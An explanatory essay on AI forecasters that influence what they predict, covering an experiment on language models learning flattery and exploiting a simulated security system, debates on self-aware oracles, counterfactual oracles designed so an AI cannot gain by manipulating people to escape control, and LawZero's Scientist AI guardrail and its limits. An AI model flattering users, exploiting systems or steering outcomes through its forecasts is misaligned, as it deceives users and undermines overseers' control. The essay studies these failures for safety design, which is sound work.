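No hypothesis allows both answers to be usually popular, or both to be usually unpopular. If the language model agrees in a share σ of its answers, the best fit is

θ = σ · pS + (1 − σ) · (1 − pH)

and it prefers to agree whenever θ is above 1/2.

Suppose agreeing with a user earns a point with probability pS = 0.6 and correcting the user earns one with probability pH = 0.9. A language model that always agrees learns θ = 0.6, concludes that corrections would earn a point only 40 per cent of the time, and keeps agreeing. One that always corrects learns θ = 0.1 and keeps correcting. Both are Berk–Nash equilibria. Occasional corrections don't change the first model's choice, because it pools its data as the seller did. If it corrects one user in ten, its best fit is θ = 0.55, which still favours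 agreeing.

If both answers usually fail, using either one makes the other look better, so neither can persist alone. Honesty is the only rationalizable behaviour, meaning the only one that can persist, when pH is above 1/2 and pS is below 1/2. For a learner with a correct model, pH would only need to be greater than pS.

To test this, the researchers asked models such as GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 to respond to false claims, for instance that the earth is flat. The instructions told each model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to check the history to see what earned it. In each round, the model answered either AGREE or CORRECT and then received a score of 0 or 1. Each run lasted 50 rounds and displayed the latest ten results to the model. The researchers repeated the run ten times for each of 100 combinations of pS and pH. The models' weights stayed fixed, so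 they learned only from the displayed results.

| Agreement usually scores | Correction usually scores | Prediction | Result in the final ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Only honesty lasts | Almost no flattery |
| Yes | No | Only flattery lasts | Almost constant flattery |
| Yes | Yes | Either can last | Flattery rates vary widely |
| No | No | Neither lasts | Most frequent switching |

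The results match the predictions, but they are weak evidence for the theory because the researchers did not measure whether the language models had these hypotheses. They assumed that pretraining and later training on human preferences had led the models to confuse satisfaction with agreement. The only alternative they considered was a learner that already knows pS and pH, and ten noisy results are not enough to determine those values.

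Simpler learners would produce much the same pattern. One such learner has no model of users and just repeats an answer after it scores and switches after it fails. If a usually successful answer scores 80 per cent of the time and a usually unsuccessful one 20 per cent, this learner agrees in 20 per cent of rounds when only correction usually scores, and in 80 per cent when only agreement does. When both usually score, it switches in 20 per cent of rounds and tends to stay with one answer for a while, so its flattery rate over ten rounds varies widely. When both usually fail, it switches in 80 per cent of rounds. The language models' behaviour was more extreme than this in the first two cases, but a learner that kept a separate success rate for each answer could behave that way without any misspecification.

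A more direct test would be to ask the language model what it expects. If it has agreed for ten rounds and scored in three of them, the theory implies that it should give corrections a 70 per cent chance of scoring. If it scored in nine, it should give them 10 per cent. A learner that judged agreement and correction separately would have no reason to change its estimate for corrections.

The paper's account of hallucination uses the same equations, but replaces agreement with fluent falsehoods and correction with truthful answers. The experiment did not test this account separately, because its task involved only agreeing with users or correcting them.

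A second experiment concerned deception. The model earned 100 points if it exploited a security system successfully, lost 100 if the system caught it, and always earned 10 for reporting honestly. Exploiting therefore has the higher expected score only if the risk of being caught is below 45 per cent. In the theory, a learner whose hypotheses all put the risk below that threshold never stops exploiting, however often it fails, because even the highest risk among its hypotheses is low enough to favour exploiting. A learner whose hypotheses all put the risk above the threshold never starts exploiting.

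The researchers created these hypothesis classes by writing them into the models' instructions. They told the "overconfident" models that the risk was below 10 per cent and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". These models kept exploiting the system almost every time, even when it always caught them. The "pessimistic" models were told that the risk was above 90 per cent and that safety was their highest priority, and they almost never exploited the system. Both results could simply show that language models follow instructions, and the pessimistic instructions changed the models' goals as well as their beliefs.

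The researchers told a third group of models to estimate the risk from experience but to keep the estimate between 10 and 60 per cent. These models exploited less as the risk rose, but often still exploited to some extent when it was well above 45 per cent. The theory counts both actions as rationalizable here, so almost any rate of exploitation would have been consistent with it. Forgetting could also explain the continued exploitation, because after ten honest rounds the displayed history contained no failures and a model might have tried again.

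The misspecification in *Epistemic Traps* concerns how users score answers and how often a security system catches intruders. It is not causation neglect, because agreeing and correcting lead to different results under every hypothesis. It also does not involve a false belief about the language model's own abilities or motives. In both experiments the probabilities stayed fixed whatever the models did, so the models had no influence on the world to overlook. An experiment on causation neglect would have to let the answers change the users, for example by making users less tolerant of correction after repeated flattery, and test whether the language model attributes the change to its own answers.

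## Deciding whether a forecaster should know about its own influence

Once an outsider has shown that a forecaster changes outcomes, its designers can either add this influence to its model or leave it out. If they leave it out, the food agency settles on its stable forecast of 50 per cent. An agency that knew the reaction function and cared only about squared error would announce either 0 or 100 per cent. These forecasts are equally accurate, but announcing 0 makes shortages rare and announcing 100 makes them very common. Knowing about its influence could therefore greatly reduce or greatly increase the harm the agency does.

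In *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing it, and "consequence-aware" if it takes them into account. Causation neglect makes a forecaster consequence-blind, but a forecaster could also be consequence-blind if it knew about its influence and didn't use that knowledge.

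A blind forecaster's learning process can favour one outcome even though the forecaster does not aim at any. Vanessa Kosoy gave a small example in reply to John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019). Each round, a system predicts A or B. If it predicts A, A happens 99 per cent of the time, and if it predicts B, B always happens. The system treats the probability of A as constant, and predicts A with probability equal to its current estimate. If the estimate is p, A happens with probability 0.99p, so the only stable estimate is zero, and the system ends up always predicting B.

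How much this matters depends on how the system uses old data. If the system is fully retrained at each update, with enough new data each time, the estimate halves every 69 updates. If it averages all its past data, the estimate shrinks only like t^(−0.01), where t is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 10³⁰ times as many rounds as the system has already seen.

### An oracle with no concept of itself

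Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed deliberately designing an oracle to be blind to its own influence. This "self-unaware" oracle has a detailed model of the world that gives no special status to the oracle or its output. In one version, a simple procedure compares a vast number of possible world-models and gives more weight to those that better predict the next piece of text or video. None of these models contains a variable for "me" or "my action". People then search the model with the most weight for, say, the most probable story in which someone cures cancer within ten years. Ordinary code writes the story to a disk, and scientists try the treatment it describes.

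Byrnes argues that a system can steer the world through its answers only if it knows what it is outputting and what that output will cause. The design removes the first kind of knowledge. The oracle may know a lot about how people react to forecasts, but it cannot connect this to the calculation it is performing.

If the treatment works, newspapers will write about the self-unaware oracle, which Byrnes imagined running on a supercomputer in Mexico. An oracle that keeps reading the news will add this machine to its model of the world, and may even read its own source code. If someone then asks how people will cure Alzheimer's disease, the most likely answer may be that scientists will consult the oracle in Mexico, so the system must predict what that oracle will tell them. Byrnes expected it to form a rough model of the machine, as it would of any other object, and thought this model was very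 unlikely to wrongly represent the machine as manipulative.

Building such a system is the harder problem. Byrnes first offered deterministic programs as examples, but withdrew them after a reader pointed out that an ordinary reinforcement learner can be a deterministic program too. Byrnes also conceded that a search through all possible predictors might find one that models itself. The remaining hope is that engineers could label some variables as facts about the world and others as facts about the system, and then prove that the two never mix.

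Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the separation would arise by default. A system that has to model itself could store its prediction machinery twice, once to make predictions and once as part of its picture of the world, but machine learning tends to favour simple models, so training should merge the two copies. Maxwell replied that a system can use one description for two things without recognising them as the same thing, just as someone can expect every stapler to work the same way without thinking that all staplers are the same object. Binder and colleagues found that language models can learn to predict their own answers, which gives Hubinger's view some support, but the finding does not cover the effects of those answers.

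### Belief in a forecaster that is always right

In a follow-up post, Maxwell argued that a forecaster can produce self-fulfilling prophecies without recognising itself, as long as it believes that some forecaster, perhaps the one in the newspapers, is always right.

Suppose such a system makes predictions by drafting a story about the future and revising it until it is plausible. It can predict how households react to warnings, and it believes that the food agency's forecasts always come true. In its first draft, the agency announces the harvest risk of 10 per cent. Households would then cause extra shortages, which would make the agency wrong, so the system raises the announced figure. It keeps revising until the figure reaches 50 per cent, so one calculation takes it to the forecast that the agency reached after many rounds of retraining. In the startup example, where forecasts of 0.1,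 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true, the system's answer would depend on its first draft.

Maxwell did not consider this outcome certain, because it requires a procedure that goes back to change the announcement to fit the result, which may make the rest of the story less plausible. A system that worked forward in time would predict the announcement from its information about the agency's methods before predicting the households' response. Byrnes accepted the argument and replied that users could avoid questions involving highly reliable predictors.

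A forecaster that has settled at a fixed point can easily come to believe that its forecasts come true, because it is perfectly calibrated and its record supports that belief. But it is a mistake to assume that its next forecast would be right no matter what method produced it.

Maxwell offered a prize for a clear account of how a system with no special concept of itself could go wrong, and gave it to a commenter called Bunthut. In Bunthut's example, the system believes that the metal box on the user's desk issues whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. The user asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. A low answer would make the user neglect the digital copies and keep more on paper, which takes paperclips. The system works out that the box would give the lowest self-fulfilling answer. Since the system is in fact the box, it gives that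 answer and is right. The system does not want paperclips. Its belief about the box could last because its own answers make the belief true, but the example does not show how a system would come to hold it.

### The danger of aiming at accuracy

Maxwell was responding to Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), about a machine that answers questions about the future. An engineer in the story treats the machine's answer and the event it predicts as the same thing, so the probability of the event given the answer is the probability of the event given itself, which is one. If the machine used this reasoning, every answer would be equally well supported, much as the model with two boxes became certain of whichever box it had opened. Maxwell objected that the machine cannot use its answer as evidence before computing it. Demski replied that the machine might still have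 a good estimate of its answer beforehand.

Demski also described how a machine and its user could reach a fixed point together without either searching for one. The user often asks the machine to predict the user's own behaviour, and tends to do what it predicts. This makes the user's behaviour more regular, and the machine learns these regularities, especially which predictions work best as suggestions. A machine that modelled this process could predict its end point immediately.

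Hudson and Treutlein explain why requiring accuracy does not determine which forecast a forecaster gives. Suppose that A would have an 80 per cent chance of happening if the forecaster announced 80 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance if it announced 30 per cent. A forecaster that maximises its expected score would announce 80 per cent, because the outcome is then less uncertain and the expected squared error is 0.16 rather than 0.21. A forecaster that simply reports the probabilities it believes has no reason to prefer either forecast, so its choice depends on some other detail of its design. Both forecasters would have had the same score on historical data, in which their forecasts never affected anything.

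Hudson and Treutlein consider the honest forecaster somewhat more likely to emerge from training because it is simpler. Both forecasters have to estimate the probabilities, but the one that exploits its influence must also work out which report would score best, and this extra step gains nothing in training. Hubinger's argument about simplicity points towards a system that recognises itself. The two arguments are compatible, since a system could recognise itself without exploiting its influence.

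In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) apply the same concern to language models that predict the future. Historical data give a model no incentive either to account for its own influence or to ignore it. A model that accounts for its influence and aims at accuracy gains by making the world more predictable. They fear this could be very dangerous, because living people are harder to predict than dead ones. They consider it plausible that models will aim at accuracy, though they do not claim that models generally will, and they think an unknown aim could be worse.

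People might prevent a harmful forecast from coming true by refusing to act on it. Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons why this protection is weak. A harmful future may look good to the people reading about it, and people may bring about a future they dislike because each of them gains individually by acting on the forecast. If a trusted model predicts a fall in the stock market, each shareholder does better by selling before the others, and the market falls. Hudson and Treutlein are a little more hopeful about the first problem. A forecast only has to look good enough for people to act on it, so the forecaster may have no incentive to make it look any better.

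### Armstrong's perverse donor

The only accurate forecast can be the one that leads to the worst outcome. Stuart Armstrong imagines a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and can afford up to £2,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict how much it will receive, then tears up the cheque and writes a new one for £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero, and the charity gets nothing. If the donor added £1 instead, the only accurate prediction would be £2,000,000.

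The result would be the same for any amount on the original cheque, or if the pound were a penny. If the donor could also fine the charity, the accurate prediction would be the largest possible fine, so self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad. Loosening the standard of accuracy doesn't help either. If any prediction within £1 counts as correct, every amount from zero to £2,000,000 is correct, and the standard gives no reason to choose one over another.

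The example depends on the slope of the donor's reaction being exactly 1. Suppose instead that the donor starts from £1,000,000, moves a share s of the way towards the prediction, and then subtracts £1. The accurate prediction is

1,000,000 − 1 / (1 − s)

which is £2 below the original amount when s is 0.5, and £100 below it when s is 0.99. A small push leads to a terrible result only if people follow the forecast almost completely.

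The danger also depends on how the forecaster reaches its answer. In Armstrong's version, with a slope of 1, a blind forecaster that starts at £1,000,000 and fully retrains each round falls by £1 per round, so it takes a million rounds to reach zero. One that averages all its data falls by only about £14 over those million rounds. A forecaster that models the donor's response and chooses the most accurate forecast announces zero immediately, to remove an error of only £1.

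Armstrong acknowledges that real donors rarely behave like this, and worries more about forecasts that give people new ideas. Suppose the owner of a company that makes $100,000 a year asks an AI system for next year's profit. If it answers zero, the owner may assume disaster is coming and close the company, which makes the answer correct. If it answers ten million, the owner may look for the one project that could earn that much and put everything into it. Armstrong also imagines a forecast of £192,116,518,914.20, whose digits spell "SUPERINT" if A is 1, B is 2, and so on. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then makes exactly that profit.

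These forecasts influence people far more than the donor's £1, but a system would have to find them first. Armstrong doubts that a simple predictor with a long record of ordinary stock market forecasts would suddenly produce one. The fear is that a system would learn gradually, starting with small effects on ordinary decisions and getting better at predicting how people respond.

### What training must reward

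Whether a system would learn in this way depends on how training uses its errors. Suppose the food agency announces a forecast of 0.6 and shortages then occur 58 per cent of the time. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, treats the outcomes as fixed and moves the forecast towards them, so the forecast falls and eventually reaches 0.5.

Training could instead try several forecasts, wait for the results and keep the most accurate. The average squared error is 0.244 for a forecast of 0.6 and 0.226 for 0.7, because shortages become more predictable as they become more common. Training would therefore keep raising the forecast until the agency announces 1. Both methods use squared error and start from 0.6, but only the second rewards the agency for influencing shortages.

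This resolves part of a disagreement between Maxwell and Lukas Finnveden, who commented on the same post. Maxwell was thinking of training on a fixed set of records, which a forecast cannot change. Finnveden was thinking of a system that forecasts the future and learns from what happens next, and expected training to favour systems that find fixed points. In the agency's case, gradient descent does lead to the fixed point, without any search for one. Trial and error leads past it to a forecast of 0 or 1, neither of which is a fixed point.

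Reinforcement learning on questions about events that were over before training began can reward accuracy but not influence. By contrast, a trading system that learns from its profits in a live market could be rewarded for moving the price.

A forecaster can learn to influence the answer to its current question even if its training counts only results up to the day that question is settled, but it can learn to make later questions easier only if training connects its current forecasts with its later performance. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when this happens in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve a system's performance. A present incentive is "revealed" if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and "hidden" if it would not.

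In one of their tests, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best predictions are zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance in the next round. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the squared error in the current round and removes the other number's variance from the error in the next, so it reduces the total error over two rounds if that variance is large enough. In another test, a system plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, so a learner gains from cooperating only if it gives the next reward more than half the weight of the current one. The researchers gave the next reward no weight, so the intended behaviour was to defect.

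Ordinary learning algorithms nearly always behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often made the false prediction or cooperated. More frequent selection made this more likely. No individual learner looked ahead, but learners that happened to invest in the next round did better and were copied.

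Shortening the horizon did not always help. Some populations learned to cooperate even when selection took place every round and counted only the latest reward. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, which raises its latest reward. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed in a similar way without any population. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, although it gave future rewards no weight. Most of its defections came after other defections and earned little, so defecting looked no better than cooperating.

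Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicts which articles users will click on. Showing an article increases interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see tend to leave. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training improved the service's accuracy faster, but also changed users' interests more and drove away most types of user faster. The extra change appeared only in systems with an accuracy above 60 per cent. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues also tried repeatedly moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that the later benefits of one learner's influence went to another. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

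All these systems were very small, and the researchers built the opportunity for influence into each environment. The experiments show that selection can teach a system to exploit an influence it does not represent, but not how often this happens in large systems.

| What training does | Influence it can reward | Result for the food agency |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only questions about past events | None | Depends on how the system generalises |
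| Moves each forecast towards the observed outcome | None directly | Announces 0.5 |
| Keeps the forecasts that prove most accurate | On the question asked | Announces 0 or 1 |
| Keeps the systems that do best over many questions | On later questions as well | Depends on which questions it can make easier |

In the first case, a capable system might still infer that forecasts affect events, and how it used this knowledge would depend on the aim it had acquired. Hudson and Treutlein point out that many aims fit historical data equally well. A system that maximises its total accuracy would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions, whereas one that minimises its total error would benefit if people stopped asking. Another might use its later answers to make its earlier forecasts come true. None of these systems would have gained anything by behaving differently in training, so good results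 on past questions cannot rule them out.

### When each choice makes sense

Leaving a forecaster unaware of its own influence does little harm when people react weakly. If the slope of the food agency's reaction function were 0.2 instead of 0.8, its stable forecast would be 12.5 per cent, close to the harvest risk of 10 per cent. Leaving the forecaster unaware is also reasonable when people react more strongly, if the designers have found all the stable forecasts and could accept any of them. It is a poor choice when the forecaster converges to a bad stable forecast, as the agency does to 50 per cent. It also does little to prevent a system from exploiting its influence if training selects systems by their results in the world they influence, since Krueger and colleagues' learners exploited their influence without needing a model of it.

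Designers may also be unable to make a capable system blind to its own influence. Hubinger and colleagues list several ways a forecast can affect its own accuracy. People may react to it, other AI systems may predict it and act on their prediction, and it may change which questions people ask next. The researchers doubt that designers could define all such effects, let alone control whether a system takes them into account.

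Awareness is more attractive when people react strongly to forecasts and some possible outcomes are much worse than others. An aware agency could tell the government, as a blind one could not, that a warning of 50 per cent would cause four fifths of the shortages it predicted. But awareness is safe only if nothing rewards the forecaster for using its influence. Designers can remove such rewards more easily from training than from whatever aim the system has acquired.

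An aware forecaster can sometimes avoid the problem by making its forecast conditional on other facts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that a correct forecast becomes possible again if those facts are observed and separate the forecast from the outcome. If announcements affect shortages only through how much households buy, the agency can forecast the risk of shortage for each level of buying, and those forecasts stay correct whatever it announces.

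If people want a single forecast and several would each come true if made, something has to choose among them. Hudson and Treutlein note that an oracle able to pick the best one for humanity would need the same good values as an AI system that acts on its own, and oracles were meant to avoid that difficulty. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that models its own influence but never learns from the effects of its answers, and leaves the choice of forecast to separate code that people can inspect.

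## Keeping the forecast's influence out of training and out of the question

A forecaster cannot learn from its own influence if it learns only from forecasts that nobody reads. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) used this idea to design the counterfactual oracle. They assumed that the system is arbitrarily intelligent, that it would earn the highest possible reward by escaping human control, and that at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it. If people always switched the oracle off before reading its answer, it would gain nothing by manipulating them, but it would also have no incentive to give a useful answer. The design creates that incentive by occasionally scoring an answer that nobody will ever read.

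### Learning only from unread answers

Each round has the same steps:

1. People ask about a quantity y that a machine can measure later, such as a share price in three months' time.
2. The oracle answers x.
3. A random draw erases the answer with a small probability r.
4. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever sees it. An automatic system waits for y and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule.
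5. Otherwise the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) compares the draw to a biased coin that puts the oracle in either "reward mode" or "read mode". *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they do not. The reward depends only on the copy in which they do not, so the oracle has no incentive to change the other copy.

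The loss function makes the difference clear. An ordinary forecaster with squared error has the expected loss

L(x) = E[ (x − y)² | people read x ]

where the distribution of y depends on x. The counterfactual oracle's loss is

L(x) = r · E[ (x − y)² | nobody reads x ]

where it does not. For the food agency, silence leads to a shortage one year in ten, so the second loss equals r · ((x − 0.1)² + 0.09). It is lowest at x = 0.1, whatever the value of r. The ordinary loss is lowest at 0 and 1.

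The agency now learns only from the erased years, so causation neglect is true of its data. A constant shortage rate correctly describes those years, though not the years in which households read the announcement. The agency's model class therefore contains the true process for its data, and its only stable belief is θ = 0.1. An agency that knew about its influence would also announce 0.1, because it could not use that influence to reduce its loss.

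The agency has to ignore the rounds in which it did not erase the forecast. If it erased one forecast in ten but averaged the outcomes of all rounds, the best fit would be θ = 0.1 + 0.72x. Its stable forecast would then be 0.1/0.28, or about 36 per cent.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of its original value plus 60 per cent of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased rounds but not on published rounds, where these numbers imply that its mean squared error should level off at about 19. A network that learned from published rounds could have removed that error by forecasting 10.5 for the same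 company, which would then earn 10.5 only because people read the forecast.

### How often to erase

Erasing answers more often speeds up learning. Suppose the food agency forecasts for 100 separate regions each year. To estimate a harvest risk of 10 per cent with a standard error of 3 percentage points, it needs 100 erased forecasts.

| Share of forecasts erased | Years needed | Forecasts lost | Forecasts people read in the meantime |
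|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 9,900 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 900 |
| 50% | 2 | 100 | 100 |

The number of lost forecasts is the same in every row. A higher erasure rate only shortens the period in which people read forecasts based on too little data. If harvests never changed, the agency could erase every forecast in its first year and almost none afterwards. But if only the last five years of data are relevant, a rate of 10 per cent leaves it with 50 usable outcomes, and its standard error never falls below about 4.2 points. The rate must also stay above zero, because if an oracle assigns zero probability to erasure, every answer has the same expected reward.

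Losing a forecast does the agency no harm, since silence prevents shortages, but people could die if a flood warning were erased. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle whose answers are erased only inside the model it uses for planning. People then receive every warning, but the oracle must have learned from some other source what happens when nobody reads one. An agency that had always announced 50 per cent could not learn this from its own records.

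### What the erased rounds leave out

A counterfactual oracle forecasts a world in which nobody reads its answer. When the food agency announces 10 per cent, shortages occur in 18 per cent of the regions that hear the announcement. If households notice this and start reacting to the frequency they observe instead of the announced figure, their expectations move towards 50 per cent, as the agency's once did, while the agency keeps announcing 10 per cent. The feedback then runs through the households' expectations instead of the agency's, so the erased rounds cannot correct it.

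The design also restricts what people can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, the answer is informative only if somebody still tests the treatment when the answer is erased. The automatic system also needs a precise question and a tamper-proof way to measure the outcome. If it forecasts something thirty years ahead, it has to wait thirty years to learn from the result.

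Short, separate rounds also matter because erasing today's answer does not undo the effects of yesterday's. Suppose hoarding becomes a habit, so that in a silent year the shortage rate is 0.1 plus 0.3 times the risk households heard the year before. With one forecast in ten erased, the agency's stable forecast is then about 14 per cent instead of 10. An oracle that optimised for future rewards could exploit such delays by publishing an answer today that made tomorrow's erased question easier. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require tasks to be episodic, with the oracle optimising only for the current round's reward. Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest that this is harder to guarantee than it looks, since selection among many learners can favour behaviour that raises rewards in later rounds even if no learner plans for them.

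Erasing one oracle's forecast may not remove the influence of forecasts if people can still hear another oracle's. Suppose two agencies forecast the same shortages, each independently erases one forecast in ten, and households listen to whichever agency is not silent. When one agency's forecast is erased, households still hear the other's nine times out of ten. Each agency therefore learns a rate of 0.1 + 0.72x from its erased rounds, where x is the other's forecast, and both settle at about 36 per cent. If a single draw erased both forecasts, they would return to 10 per cent. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid people to put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle may predict this and forecast what happens when people read the second one's answer. They also allow one erasure to cover many questions. If the food agency fell silent in every region at once,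 shoppers could no longer carry an announcement's effects across regional borders, but the agency would have fewer separate years to learn from.

Hubinger and colleagues doubt that it is enough to ask a model about a world in which nobody sees its prediction, because other AI systems may anticipate that prediction. They conclude that people would probably have to ask about a world without any powerful AI systems. The more people rely on such systems, the less that world resembles the real one.

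### Asking about a world without the answer

Designers can also make the erasure hypothetical. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking a predictor how probable an event would be if the prediction had no influence, for example because someone deleted it immediately. The paper warns that if this hypothetical contradicts the predictor's training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid. It therefore proposes leaving the answer unchanged and having a separate copy of the predictor judge whether showing it to people might cause harm.

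Heitzig objects that such a question is about the wrong world, because anyone who reads the answer knows that the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false. "We are not in that situation and never were," Heitzig writes. In a worked version of the startup example, the chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer, so a counterfactual oracle would answer 0.4. The founder and investors wanted to know what would actually happen to their company, but once they had read this answer, the chance of success would be about 0.31.

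A counterfactual forecast can still be useful when its premise is false. A government deciding whether to build up food reserves needs to know that harvests fail one year in ten, and the forecast provides that figure. Warnings often should describe what would happen if nobody received them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that when people ask an oracle to identify future risks, they want its predictions to prevent themselves from coming true. A flood forecast that assumes nobody acts is a good reason to act, even though acting makes it false. If people react only weakly to a forecast, the world with it is also nearly the same as the world without it.

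These replies work for readers who know they are getting a baseline. They do not help the founder, who asked about the world in which people read the answer. She would also need an estimate of how the answer changes her chances.

Heitzig cites *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) among the works that recommend counterfactual questions, but the objection does not apply to their question. They propose asking, for many values of q, how probable an event would be if the system answered q. For the food agency, the correct reply is 0.1 + 0.8q. The premise becomes true for whichever q the system then announces. But the replies do not determine which q it should announce, and Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that making the replies accurate is an open problem.

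### The Scientist AI Predictor

Fornasiere and colleagues work at LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero's planned system, Scientist AI, separates predicting from deciding what to announce. In the formal version, which Bengio and colleagues give, a neural network called the Predictor estimates probabilities, and ordinary code called the Scaffold decides which estimates to release.

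The Predictor learns from a dataset that records most texts as claims by a particular source. If a thousand web pages state that the earth is flat, the dataset contains a thousand true records that somebody wrote this, and the Predictor has to infer whether the claim itself is true. Training moves its estimates towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad prior and this dataset.

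Three rules are meant to keep the Predictor's influence out of its training:

- The dataset stays fixed during a training run, so nothing that happens after the Predictor answers can affect that run.
- No part of training may reward a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, whether real or predicted. This also forbids developers to choose between saved versions of the network by how well their forecasts turned out after release.
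- The Predictor treats its own released answer as an intervention, do(answer = q). Setting q may change its estimates about the future but not about the past. It therefore avoids the mistake of the model that took its own choice of box as evidence of where the prize was.

The Predictor may therefore know that warnings cause hoarding. Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching it about such effects by creating small artificial situations in which forecasts change outcomes and adding the results to the dataset.

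Choosing the forecast is the Scaffold's job. It looks for a value q that the Predictor would still endorse after taking its release into account:

q = Q(event | do(answer = q))

If several values qualify, the Scaffold must choose by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the value with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If none qualifies, it can release the value that comes closest to qualifying.

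For the food agency, only 0.5 qualifies, so a perfectly informed Scientist AI would give the same forecast as the agency that knew nothing of its influence. But the Predictor would also correctly predict that the risk falls to 10 per cent if no forecast is released. Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold's Guardrail compares the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), with and without the release. A 50 per cent risk has log-odds of 0 and a 10 per cent risk has log-odds of about −2.2, so announcing the forecast raises the log-odds by about 2.2. The Guardrail withholds the forecast if the designers have listed shortages as a harm and set the limit below 2.2. If they didn't think to list shortages, the system announces 50 per cent.

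### What the safety theorem assumes

Bengio and colleagues also address the possibility that training might accidentally produce a Predictor that steers events towards some harm. They call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even behind the Guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. To bound the probability of this, they sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when training starts from random weights, and let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. Then at every training step

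P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C · R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, for example, the probability would be at most one in a million. The bound holds because the dangerous share is at most C · R in each band, and therefore also on average over all bands.

The main question is therefore whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many mistakes that fit together. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each user. The Guardrail would have to fail to detect the danger at all 10,000 moments. If each failure had a probability of 1 in 100 and all were independent, the probability of 10,000 failures would be 10^(−20,000). This example only illustrates the scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. They expect C to be small because training contains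 no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors.

The mistakes need not be independent, because a single error, causation neglect, could produce them all. A Predictor that believed its answers had no effect would estimate the same risk of harm whether or not the Scaffold released them. The Guardrail would then never withhold anything. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring training to give enough weight to questions about the effects of releasing an answer. They concede that nobody can directly compute R or C in practice, and that tests could show that a proposed value of R is too low but could not confirm it.

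The theorem also measures harm by the Bayesian posterior, not by what really happens. If the posterior gave no weight to an effect of announcements on shortages, no Predictor would count as dangerous, R would be zero, and the bound would hold even if announcements led households to empty the shelves. Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the dataset is informative enough for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. They must also assume that the posterior's own guarded answers stay within the limit on harm, and that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer events. The result covers one Predictor at a time, so it does not address systems that influence one another as the two food agencies did.

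LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its theorem as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says the theorem does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. A stable but wrong belief about the forecaster's influence would be an honest mistake.

### When the data already contain earlier forecasts

Even with the training rules, the food agency's archive may not show whether announcements cause shortages. Suppose it covers decades in which the agency always announced 50 per cent and half of all regions then had shortages. One hypothesis is that harvests fail half the time and announcements have no effect. Another is that harvests fail one year in ten and announcements cause the remaining shortages. Both give every recorded outcome a probability of one half, so the archive cannot change the odds between them. A prior that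 favours simple hypotheses gives more weight to the one without an effect. If, for instance, the effect takes ten extra bits to describe, the odds against it start at 1,024 to 1 and remain there after a century of identical announcements.

Training on a fixed dataset removes any reward for creating this pattern, but the pattern is already in the data. Adding more records of the same kind does not help. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add the observed consequences of a Predictor's answers, as ordinary records, to the dataset for a later training run. If each new Predictor announces 50 per cent, each new batch of data seems to confirm it. The incentive could also return if developers kept whichever designs had made the most accurate forecasts, because this selection between training runs would reward designs whose forecasts influenced the outcomes.

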